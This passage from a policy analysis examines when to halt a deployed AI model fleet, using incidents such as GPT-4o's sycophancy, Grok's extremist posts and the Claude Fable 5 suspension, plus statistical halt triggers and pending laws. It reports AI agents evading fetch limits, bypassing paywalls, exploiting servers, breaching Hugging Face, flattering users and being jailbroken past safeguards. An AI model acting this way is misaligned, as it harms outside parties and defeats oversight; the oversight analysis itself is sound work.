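| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but none named sycophancy |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of this version, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its user trials also looked at such ratings. People often like to hear that they are right, so the same bias could distort both the training and the test, just as one bad calibration procedure disabled both relief valves in the nuclear example. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing the problem.

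OpenAI gave the trial results more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to block a release over bad behaviour even if its metrics are good.

Since the update had changed the weights, every copy of the new version had the same tendency to flatter, and OpenAI released that version to all its users within two days. A single flattering answer looks harmless, so the pattern became obvious only once many people compared their experiences. As in the A320 recall, recovery was easy because there was an earlier version that people already trusted. OpenAI could therefore withdraw the faulty one without first understanding exactly what had gone wrong in training.

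### Grok's posts on X

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks in public replies to users on the social network X. xAI deleted posts and disabled Grok's replies on X that afternoon. Four days later, xAI explained that an update on the evening of 7 July had restored old instructions for about 16 hours. They told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people, so it repeated extremist views that users had expressed. xAI removed the instructions and rewrote the surrounding software.

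xAI did not withdraw the model itself. It said that its other Grok services were unaffected, and it launched a new version, Grok 4, a day after the posts. A narrow response made sense if the instructions were the whole problem, but the model's weights may also have contributed. A model with different weights might have refused to imitate an extremist, whatever its instructions. xAI could have tested this by giving the same instructions and posts to other models, but it did not mention doing so in its explanation.

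Disabling the replies did not undo their effects. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and sometimes answered "MechaHitler", a name Grok had called itself in the July posts and that had since become a joke online. A rollback can't stop this kind of cascade, in which one version's mistakes become search results for the next. xAI had to correct the answer separately.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

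Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers three days after releasing them on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

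Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. The models were still running when the deadline passed.

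The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before making the models available to any foreign national, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

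The order itself was only a partial restriction, since American users could have kept both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). How much of a fleet a restriction stops can therefore depend on what the operator already knows about its users. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could still switch to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

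### The dispute over the evidence

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the standard Mythos had set. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access itself.

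Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It considered the bypass narrow and knew of no bypass that had led to a harmful result. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, so nobody could release a new model if one narrow finding were enough for a recall. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

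Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Many weaker models found the same software vulnerabilities. The report also demonstrated how to exploit one vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could reproduce that demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Most outside security experts who spoke publicly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that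 the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", as quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

Many of these critics used such models in their own work and wanted them back, but that doesn't make their argument wrong. Their claim that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws (quoted in Fortune by Kahn, 2026) is harder to accept, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at this than any other model. The company argues only that Fable 5's safeguards kept users from accessing those abilities.

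Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The security researcher Peter Girnus says in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic and the government were already in conflict. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

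Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of what a more persistent attacker might have obtained, because it covered only the results in Amazon's report. Testers had spent thousands of hours looking for gaps before the release, yet Amazon went to officials two days after it, so it was reasonable to wonder what else people would find. That could have justified a short pause to check. But the order named no specific fault for Anthropic to correct, and on the public evidence the bypass was a weak reason to remove the model from everyone.

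The decision also received little review. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), an 18 June letter to Lutnick, raised questions about what this new use of export controls would mean for the rest of the AI industry.

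### How access returned

The government first allowed a partial return. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of named organisations, including their foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Listing organisations avoided the problem of checking individual users. It also meant the version with fewer safeguards came back first, because the government was now judging who would use the model as well as what it could do.

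Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. After three days in service, it had been withdrawn for 19.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Anthropic found that the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If exactly 99% of attempts failed, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than were blocked before. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to fix the weakness would make the model less useful to defenders.

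The technical change was probably not the main reason for the return. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes a statement in which Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. He had also obtained promises, which according to DW included detecting and addressing security risks proactively.

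Anthropic publicly committed to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, devote staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. It also began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The commitments gave officials more reason to expect early notice of the next problem, but they did not change the copies that went back into service on 1 July.

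### A precedent without a common-cause failure

The suspension is the clearest precedent so far for halting a fleet of AI models. It covered every customer, including those who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and it took less than five hours from the written order. Amazon's researchers had found the weakness by testing, and nobody reported that any customer's copy had caused harm, so the case is not an example of copies failing together.

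All copies of Fable 5 had the same safeguards, so an attacker who published the technique could have exposed the whole fleet at once. Officials acted before that happened. Nuclear analysts would call the weakness a conditioning event without a trigger event. The case therefore adds nothing to estimates of how often a shock occurs or how many copies fail in one, and recording it in a failure database as millions of failed copies would be a mistake.

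For customers, however, the suspension caused the kind of correlated loss that Leung and colleagues had expected from a regulator's order. Everyone who relied on Fable 5 lost it on the same evening, no matter how well their own copy had worked.

### Anthropic's restriction on internet access

In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude sometimes took unintended actions on real websites, both in evaluations and when staff used it for their own work. The suspension removed one tool from a limited group of copies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to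 evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

Anthropic had already paused some training that summer after more serious incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In one of them, another organisation had misconfigured a test environment, so a model without its usual safeguards could reach the internet. Detection was slow in at least one of the later cases. Press reports identified a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted to a Philadelphia police website in July, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

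Cutting off internet access protects outside websites from these evaluations whatever causes the behaviour, much as the steel box around the 787's battery contained a fire that nobody could fully explain. But it makes the evaluations less realistic. If the behaviour comes from the weights, customers' copies with web access may show it too, and Anthropic now has fewer chances to see it first in its own tests.

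## What evidence should trigger a halt

When one copy of a model does something dangerous, its operator has to judge whether the other copies would do the same. If the cause is a defect in the weights, every copy has it. But the cause may be something that only one customer's copy had, such as a badly written prompt or a corrupted document. The cause is usually still unknown when the operator has to decide whether to halt every copy.

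### What one failure implies about the others

Nuclear engineers face the same question when one of several generators fails. Appendix E of NUREG/CR-5485, the 1998 guide, explains how to revise the probability of a common-cause failure after one unit has failed. The current NRC handbook applies the method to three diesel generators, each with a 2.7% chance of failing to keep running. Before any failure, the chance of losing all three at least partly through a shared cause is about 1 in 10,000. After generator A has failed, that chance is 37 times higher, about 1 in 260.

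The new figure is the sum

Q_2α_1 + Q_1α_2 + α_3

With probability α_1, the cause of A's failure affected only A, and the plant loses the other two generators if a separate shared cause disables both (Q_2). With probability α_2, the cause also disabled one other generator, and the plant loses the third if it fails on its own (Q_1). With probability α_3, the cause disabled all three. This last term is 0.0035, or 89% of the total, so after one failure most of the common-cause risk comes from the chance that all three generators share its cause.

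The NRC tells its analysts to use the higher figure even if tests show that the other generators work. The chance that A's failure disabled all three is still well under 1%, so staff will nearly always find the others working. The NRC calculates this figure after the event to judge how serious a plant's mistake was, and counting the passed tests would leave out the small chance that the mistake could have disabled all three. In a separate guide, the NRC reports that this adjustment is often a large part of the risk it assigns to a mistake. An operator deciding whether to keep a fleet running has a different purpose and should count test results, but a test of AI copies is informative only if it recreates the conditions of the failure.

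Analysts also have to look at the underlying mistake instead of the part that broke, because poor maintenance can damage different parts in different generators. Similarly, a model that misjudges what it is allowed to do might delete a database at one company and email a confidential file at another. An operator who searched only for deleted databases would miss the emailed file.

The nuclear method is less helpful with near misses. If generator A's chance of failing rises from 2.7% to 10%, the common-cause figure rises only from 1.05 to 1.16 in 10,000. This is mainly a limitation of the nuclear model, which leaves the shared terms unchanged unless all three generators get worse. For a defect in an AI model's weights, a near miss can be as informative as an accident. If an agent tries to delete customer records and a permission setting stops it, the model still chose a dangerous action, and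 another customer's copy may have no such setting.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Nobody has measured an equivalent of α_3 for AI copies, so an operator has to start from a judgement. Suppose the operator put the chance of a fleet-wide defect at 1% before the event, and thinks the event is 50 times more likely if the defect exists than if it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the prior odds of 1 to 99 are multiplied by 50, which gives 50 to 99, or a probability of about 34%.

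Suppose also that each day of a halt causes 1 unit of harm through lost service, and prevents 20 units if the defect is real. On average, a halt then prevents more harm than it causes when the probability of a defect is above 5%. At 34%, it prevents about 7 times as much harm as it causes, so the operator should halt the fleet even though the defect probably doesn't exist.

This conclusion is fairly robust, because with the same 1% prior, an event only about five times more likely if the defect exists would be enough to justify a halt. The severity of the harm matters as much as the strength of the evidence, as the table shows for an event 50 times more likely if the defect exists.

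| Harm prevented per day if the defect is real | Halting pays above | Smallest prior that justifies a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 50% | 2% |
| 20 units | 5% | 0.1% |
| 200 units | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 2,000 units | 0.05% | 0.001% |

The bottom rows also show a weakness of the rule. Nobody can tell a prior of 0.001% from one of 0.1%, so if the possible harm is large enough, an official could use the calculation to justify a halt after almost any event. For very severe harms, agreeing beforehand on what kinds of events justify a halt is probably better than arguing about the prior afterwards.

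The threshold for halting depends on how reversible both the harm and the halt are. If the operator could later undo half the harm, for instance by refunding wrong payments, a halt would prevent only 10 units a day and the threshold would rise to 10%. If stopping and restarting the fleet adds a one-time loss of 10 units to the daily loss, a two-day halt loses 12 units and prevents at most 40, so the threshold is 30%. A ten-day halt loses 20 units and prevents up to 200, so the threshold is 10%. A halt could also cause irreversible harm if people's safety depends on the copies' work, such as watching hospital patients.

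A full halt is rarely the only choice. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of restriction that a developer can combine: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, prohibiting some uses, and shutting the model down. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, people use a model's agents for cyberattacks and political destabilisation. The developer lowers customers' hourly request limit but exempts those already approved for safety-critical work, such as emergency services.

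Suppose such a restriction causes a loss of 0.1 units a day and prevents 16 of the 20 units of harm. It is worthwhile whenever the probability of a defect is above 0.6%. A full halt adds another 0.9 units of loss and prevents only 4 more units of harm, so the further step is worthwhile only above 22.5%. In this example the restriction is the better choice when the probability is between 0.6% and 22.5%, but at 34% the operator should halt the fleet.

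### One event in a small fleet and in a large one

The factor of 50 is the hardest number in the example to justify, partly because it depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose each copy of a sound model does some dangerous act once in 10 million days on average, and each copy of a defective model does it once in 10,000. In a trial with 1,000 copies, the chance of seeing the act on a given day is 0.01% without the defect and 9.5% with it. Seeing it therefore multiplies the odds of a defect by about 950.

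In a fleet of a million copies, the chance of seeing the act at least once in a day is 9.5% without the defect and practically 100% with it. Learning only that the act has happened therefore multiplies the odds of the defect by about ten. The exact count is far more informative, because a defective fleet would produce about 100 such acts a day. If the operator is confident that it detected every case, a day with exactly one act is strong evidence against this defect, though not against a defect triggered only by rarer inputs.

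The first serious failure in a small trial should cause more alarm than the first in a very large fleet. In the large fleet, the operator mainly has to check whether there are more serious failures than a sound model would produce.

### Monitoring a count over time

An operator who checks for a high count every day will eventually see one by chance. If nothing is wrong and each day's check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 79% of 30-day months will include at least one.

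Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, updates a likelihood ratio after every session. The ratio is how many times more probable the record so far would be if the model had a defect than if it were operating normally. Suppose one session in 10,000 normally fails, and one in 1,000 fails if there is a defect. The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 10, and each session without a failure multiplies it by about 0.9991.

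The operator chooses the error rates in advance. For a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real defect, the test raises an alarm when the ratio reaches about 90 (0.9/0.01) and clears the fleet when it falls to about 0.1 (0.1/0.99). Two failures in the first 120 sessions raise the alarm, as do three in the first 2,700 or so. About 2,550 sessions without a failure clear the fleet. As Bhardwaj and colleagues note, such a test needs far fewer sessions on average than one with a fixed sample size.

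Wald's error rates apply if the operator follows the stopping rule. But operators keep monitoring a fleet after 2,550 sessions, and they may decide to look at the figures because of a worrying newspaper story. Statisticians have since developed tests that remain valid whenever someone stops, which are easiest to understand as a series of bets. The operator starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and, before each session, bets part of it on a failure, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were normal. If the failure rate stays at or below normal, an alarm set at 20 units has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, however long the fleet runs and however often the operator looks.

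Bhardwaj and colleagues use a test of this kind to certify that a group of agents is reliable enough, so a false positive there means certifying a group that isn't. The error rate in their trials was at most 4.71% for every bet size they allowed. With the best bet size, the method gives the same ratio as Wald's test.

After a long period of normal service, these tests can be slow to detect a new fault. If the money has fallen to 0.001 units and each failure multiplies it by 10, it takes five failures in quick succession to trigger the alarm instead of two. The operator should therefore start a new test after every update, although each new test has its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

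### Reports that share a cause

Wald's calculation multiplies the ratio by 10 for each failure because it treats sessions as independent. Suppose three copies give dangerous advice within an hour because their search tool returned the same false web page. Counting the three reports separately multiplies the odds of a defect by 1,000 and raises a 1% prior to 91%, while counting them as one event raises it to only 9%.

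Reports can also be correlated even when the failures are independent. After one complaint becomes well known, other users look for the same fault and report it, so the number of reports rises even if the model behaves exactly as before.

Even a small correlation between copies can make an alarm designed for independent copies go off too often. If 1,000 independent copies each fail on 1% of days, an alarm set at more than 20 failures a day goes off about once every two years. If the correlation between the copies is 0.01, the beta-binomial model implies that the alarm goes off about once a week. An operator should base the limit on how much the daily number of failures has varied in the past.

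The betting test assumes that the next session is no more likely to fail than normal, whatever has happened so far. The sessions don't have to be independent. While a false web page is misleading many copies, the next session is more likely to fail than normal, so an alarm is correct. But the operator can't tell from the alarm whether the fault lies in the weights or in the search tool, and halting every copy may be the wrong response.

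To judge whether failures come from a defect in the model's weights, the operator can group the reports by what they have in common, such as a prompt, tool, server or news event, and count each group once. Three failures at companies with different prompts, tools and data centres are much better evidence of such a defect than 300 failures in one company's product.

### Kinds of trigger

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers decide, before an incident, which specific thresholds will trigger a response. They warn that monitoring systems can overwhelm staff with data, and that designers have to limit both false alarms and missed incidents. No single kind of trigger limits both well.

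| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A count or rate above a limit | Detects mild faults that no single user would notice | Too slow for rare, severe failures | Look for what the cases share |
| One severe event | Fast | The cause may be peculiar to one copy | Restrict the function involved |
| A reproduced defect with a known mechanism | Shows which copies have the defect | Takes time to establish | Restrict or halt, depending on severity |
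| A severe event that nobody can explain | Covers causes that nobody foresaw | Reveals little about how many copies are at risk | Halt briefly while investigating |
| Loss of monitoring | Works before any known harm | The fleet may be perfectly sound | Restrict high-risk uses and set a deadline |

Reproducing a failure is the most direct way to find out whether other copies share its cause. The operator can send the same request to fresh copies without the customer's tools and documents. If they fail as often as the original did, the cause must be something they all share. If they don't fail, the result is weaker evidence, because a defect that appears in one attempt in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 attempts.

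Even a reproduced defect doesn't always justify a halt, because it may be harmless or affect only requests that nobody makes. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends that the US government reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, and test it on other companies' models. Testing other models helps to show what a halt would achieve, because attackers can switch to any that give the same dangerous answer.

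An unexplained event can call for a stronger response than an explained one. If the operator knows that a faulty search tool caused the harm, removing the tool is enough, but if the cause is unknown, only a full halt covers every possibility. Regulators have differed over how much explanation to wait for. EASA acted on a suspected cause after one A320 descended briefly, while the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying until physical evidence linked two crashes.

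Loss of monitoring is different because it lets an existing defect go on doing harm unnoticed, without making a defect more likely to exist. Suppose a new fleet-wide defect appears on one day in 1,000, and working monitoring would find it quickly. If the monitoring fails, the chance that the fleet has an undetected defect grows each day and after about 51 days passes 5%, the threshold for halting in the earlier example. If the defect would do 200 units of harm a day instead of 20, the operator could run the fleet unmonitored for only about five days before a halt was justified, and at 2,000 units for half a day. A sensible trigger is therefore a limit on time without monitoring, which should be shorter for more dangerous uses.

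### Triggers in developers' safety frameworks

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve leading AI developers that have published policies on managing the most severe risks. The policies of the three largest rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model dangerous without stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. These thresholds are useful for deciding whether to release a model, but an operator facing an incident needs rules based on what the copies have done.

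Anthropic's policy used to come closer to setting a firm trigger. The company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

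In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing". The research threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI plausibly accounts for a doubling of the pace of progress. But the policy's main text doesn't specify what number or type of incidents would lead to a halt. Anthropic publishes its main risk assessments every three to six months, which is far too slow for a fault that appears overnight.

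OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Those figures define which risks the company has to manage, not the level of harm at which it would halt a fleet. Under the company's incident response plan, staff rate an incident's severity, look for its root cause and, "if necessary", act to contain it. The published outline does not specify what makes containment necessary, or how the failure of one copy should change the assessment of the others.

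Two parts of OpenAI's framework could become useful triggers. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. It could make each condition measurable and give it a fixed response, although the framework doesn't require that. The framework also ranks models by how hard they are to control. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it can, among other things, reliably evade detection, including by systems that monitor its written reasoning. If a deployed model turned out to have that ability, OpenAI could no longer rely on part of its monitoring, but the framework doesn't link the tier to a halt.

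The other documents leave similar gaps. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also built on capability levels. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it an improvement on the previous version but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

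A single event can matter more than any of these levels. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal test. OpenAI tightened its controls, paused its largest planned training run of that type and began preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework. Because the company paused training, no customer lost service, so the case does not show that it would halt a deployed fleet as readily.

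Some vagueness in the criteria for a halt is reasonable, because nobody can list every dangerous event in advance, and a company might work around a precise limit. The National Academies opposed fixed thresholds for grounding aircraft for a similar reason. But developers could make specific promises about the evidence, such as trying to reproduce any severe failure on fresh copies within a day.

### Scales for the severity of a jailbreak

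Developers have begun to draft a common scale for only one kind of incident, jailbreaks. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. Soon afterwards it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 3 July. CNAS had proposed its own scale a week earlier. Both scales use four measures, three of which largely match.

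| Question | Anthropic's measure | CNAS's measure |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the model reveals? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily can attackers get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much skill and effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation | None |
| Does it work in one exchange, a conversation or a long agent task? | None | Depth |

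Anthropic adds a jailbreak's scores on four measures to assign it a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. Staff may then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous result, if nobody can fix it soon, or if attackers could combine it with another jailbreak.

Capability gain measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. A score of zero on this factor alone makes the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

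This is a sensible way to judge what halting one model would achieve, but a dangerous ability stops counting once enough models have it, even if the total harm is growing. The scale also favours Anthropic's side of the Fable 5 dispute. Weaker models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had obtained, so the finding would probably have scored close to zero for capability gain. That doesn't make the scale wrong, but a government would have good reason to want its own experts to do the scoring.

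The draft doesn't call for a halt at any severity level. For the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary safeguards as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, and by then a halt would be too late to prevent the first harm. CNAS lists cutting off public access as a possible response, along with patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly and requiring proof of identity. It recommends stronger and faster responses to higher risks but doesn't match each response to a severity level.

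A jailbreak alone is weak evidence that a model is unusually dangerous. CNAS notes that the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. If experts can do this to almost any leading model, finding a jailbreak does little to show that one model is more dangerous than the others. The decision to halt has to depend on what attackers can do with the jailbreak and how quickly it could spread.

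### Acting before there is proof

The best argument for halting early is that proof of a defect often comes only with a second incident. In the example with a 34% probability of a defect, each day of waiting adds 6.7 units of expected harm and preserves 1 unit of service. The operator might become certain after a week, but by then the expected harm would be 47 units. Under its precautionary approach to capability thresholds, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed one when it could not rule that out. A similar rule would not work for halting deployed fleets, because no operator can rule out a hidden defect.

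Operators who halt early will also be wrong most of the time. Of the halts an operator orders when the probability of failure is exactly 5%, 19 in 20 will be unnecessary. That can be the right policy when a failure would do 20 times as much harm as a halt, but it is hard to defend to customers who have lost their service several times for no visible reason. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that restricts a model may damage its reputation, lose income and face legal trouble, and that competitors who care less about safety may overtake it.

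Frequent halts may also make people less willing to report problems. Suppose ten employees notice signs of a defect. If each has a 30% chance of reporting them, the chance that at least one does is 97%. If each person's chance falls to 5% because they expect any report to shut down the company's main product, the chance of at least one report drops to 40%. These invented figures show how a very sensitive trigger could leave the operator knowing less. Companies already have little incentive to invite bad news. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, most AI labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 is an exception, and accepts reports from anyone without requiring a confidentiality agreement.

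Both concerns are easier to address if an unconfirmed report does not lead straight to a halt. The operator can first restrict the function involved for the day or two it takes to try to reproduce the failure. If the failure appears on fresh copies and is severe enough, the operator would then halt all copies. The operator should halt them sooner if the possible harm is irreversible and no restriction would contain it, because even a short wait could then do more harm than a mistaken halt.

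## Who can order a halt, how it is carried out and when service resumes

The developer of a model can usually halt it faster than any government can, because most customers reach the model through servers that the developer runs or rents. The developer can block an account, remove a tool, restore an earlier version or stop answering requests. But Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, points out in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no US law requires developers to keep the ability to shut a model down. A developer also has no control over other companies' models, even if they have the same defect.

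### Powers that governments already have

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. This power has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers only the EU market. Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, while a recall also takes it away from those who already have it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is likely to evaluate the model and talk to the provider first, so the power probably suits a lasting danger better than a sudden one.

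The US government has no general power to take a dangerous model out of service, so the Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to dealing with a defect, which an American user could exploit as easily as a foreign one.

State laws mainly help officials learn of an incident. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. None of the three is a recall law, and the 15-day limit is long for a software fault, since OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic version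 of GPT-4o within four days.

### Bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to fill this gap, but Congress had passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

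| Proposal | Who could halt a model | Main condition | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS | A serious incident has already occurred | In a House committee since July |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce Department | Written finding of an imminent catastrophic risk | Under revision by one of its sponsors |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department | A serious and immediate danger | Discussion draft |
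| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Models would need approval before release | Announced on 3 December |

The Kill Switch Act defines four kinds of incident. A model might resist a shutdown, hide something from a monitoring system, or unintentionally kill at least 10 people or cause $100 million of damage. The fourth kind is a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Loss of control has no minimum level of harm, so a coding agent that removed a safety restriction without permission could qualify, while a model whose bad medical advice killed nine people might not.

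The incident must also happen outside structured testing. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 by testing it, so the bill would probably not have allowed the June suspension. The bill also covers only operators that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that would exempt a model released this year, though DHS could change the definition by rule.

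The bill may not cover the event that prompted it. In July 2026, an agent built on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal OpenAI evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is broader. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its deployment, and could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. That version counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage, according to PolicyRisk's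 summary of the bill.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. The Secretary might therefore have to judge a model before government evaluators were working inside the companies. The sponsors call the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", so a state could go further (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three Commerce bills would override stronger state laws. As recently as September, a Senate draft would have overridden them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

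### From removing a tool to a full shutdown

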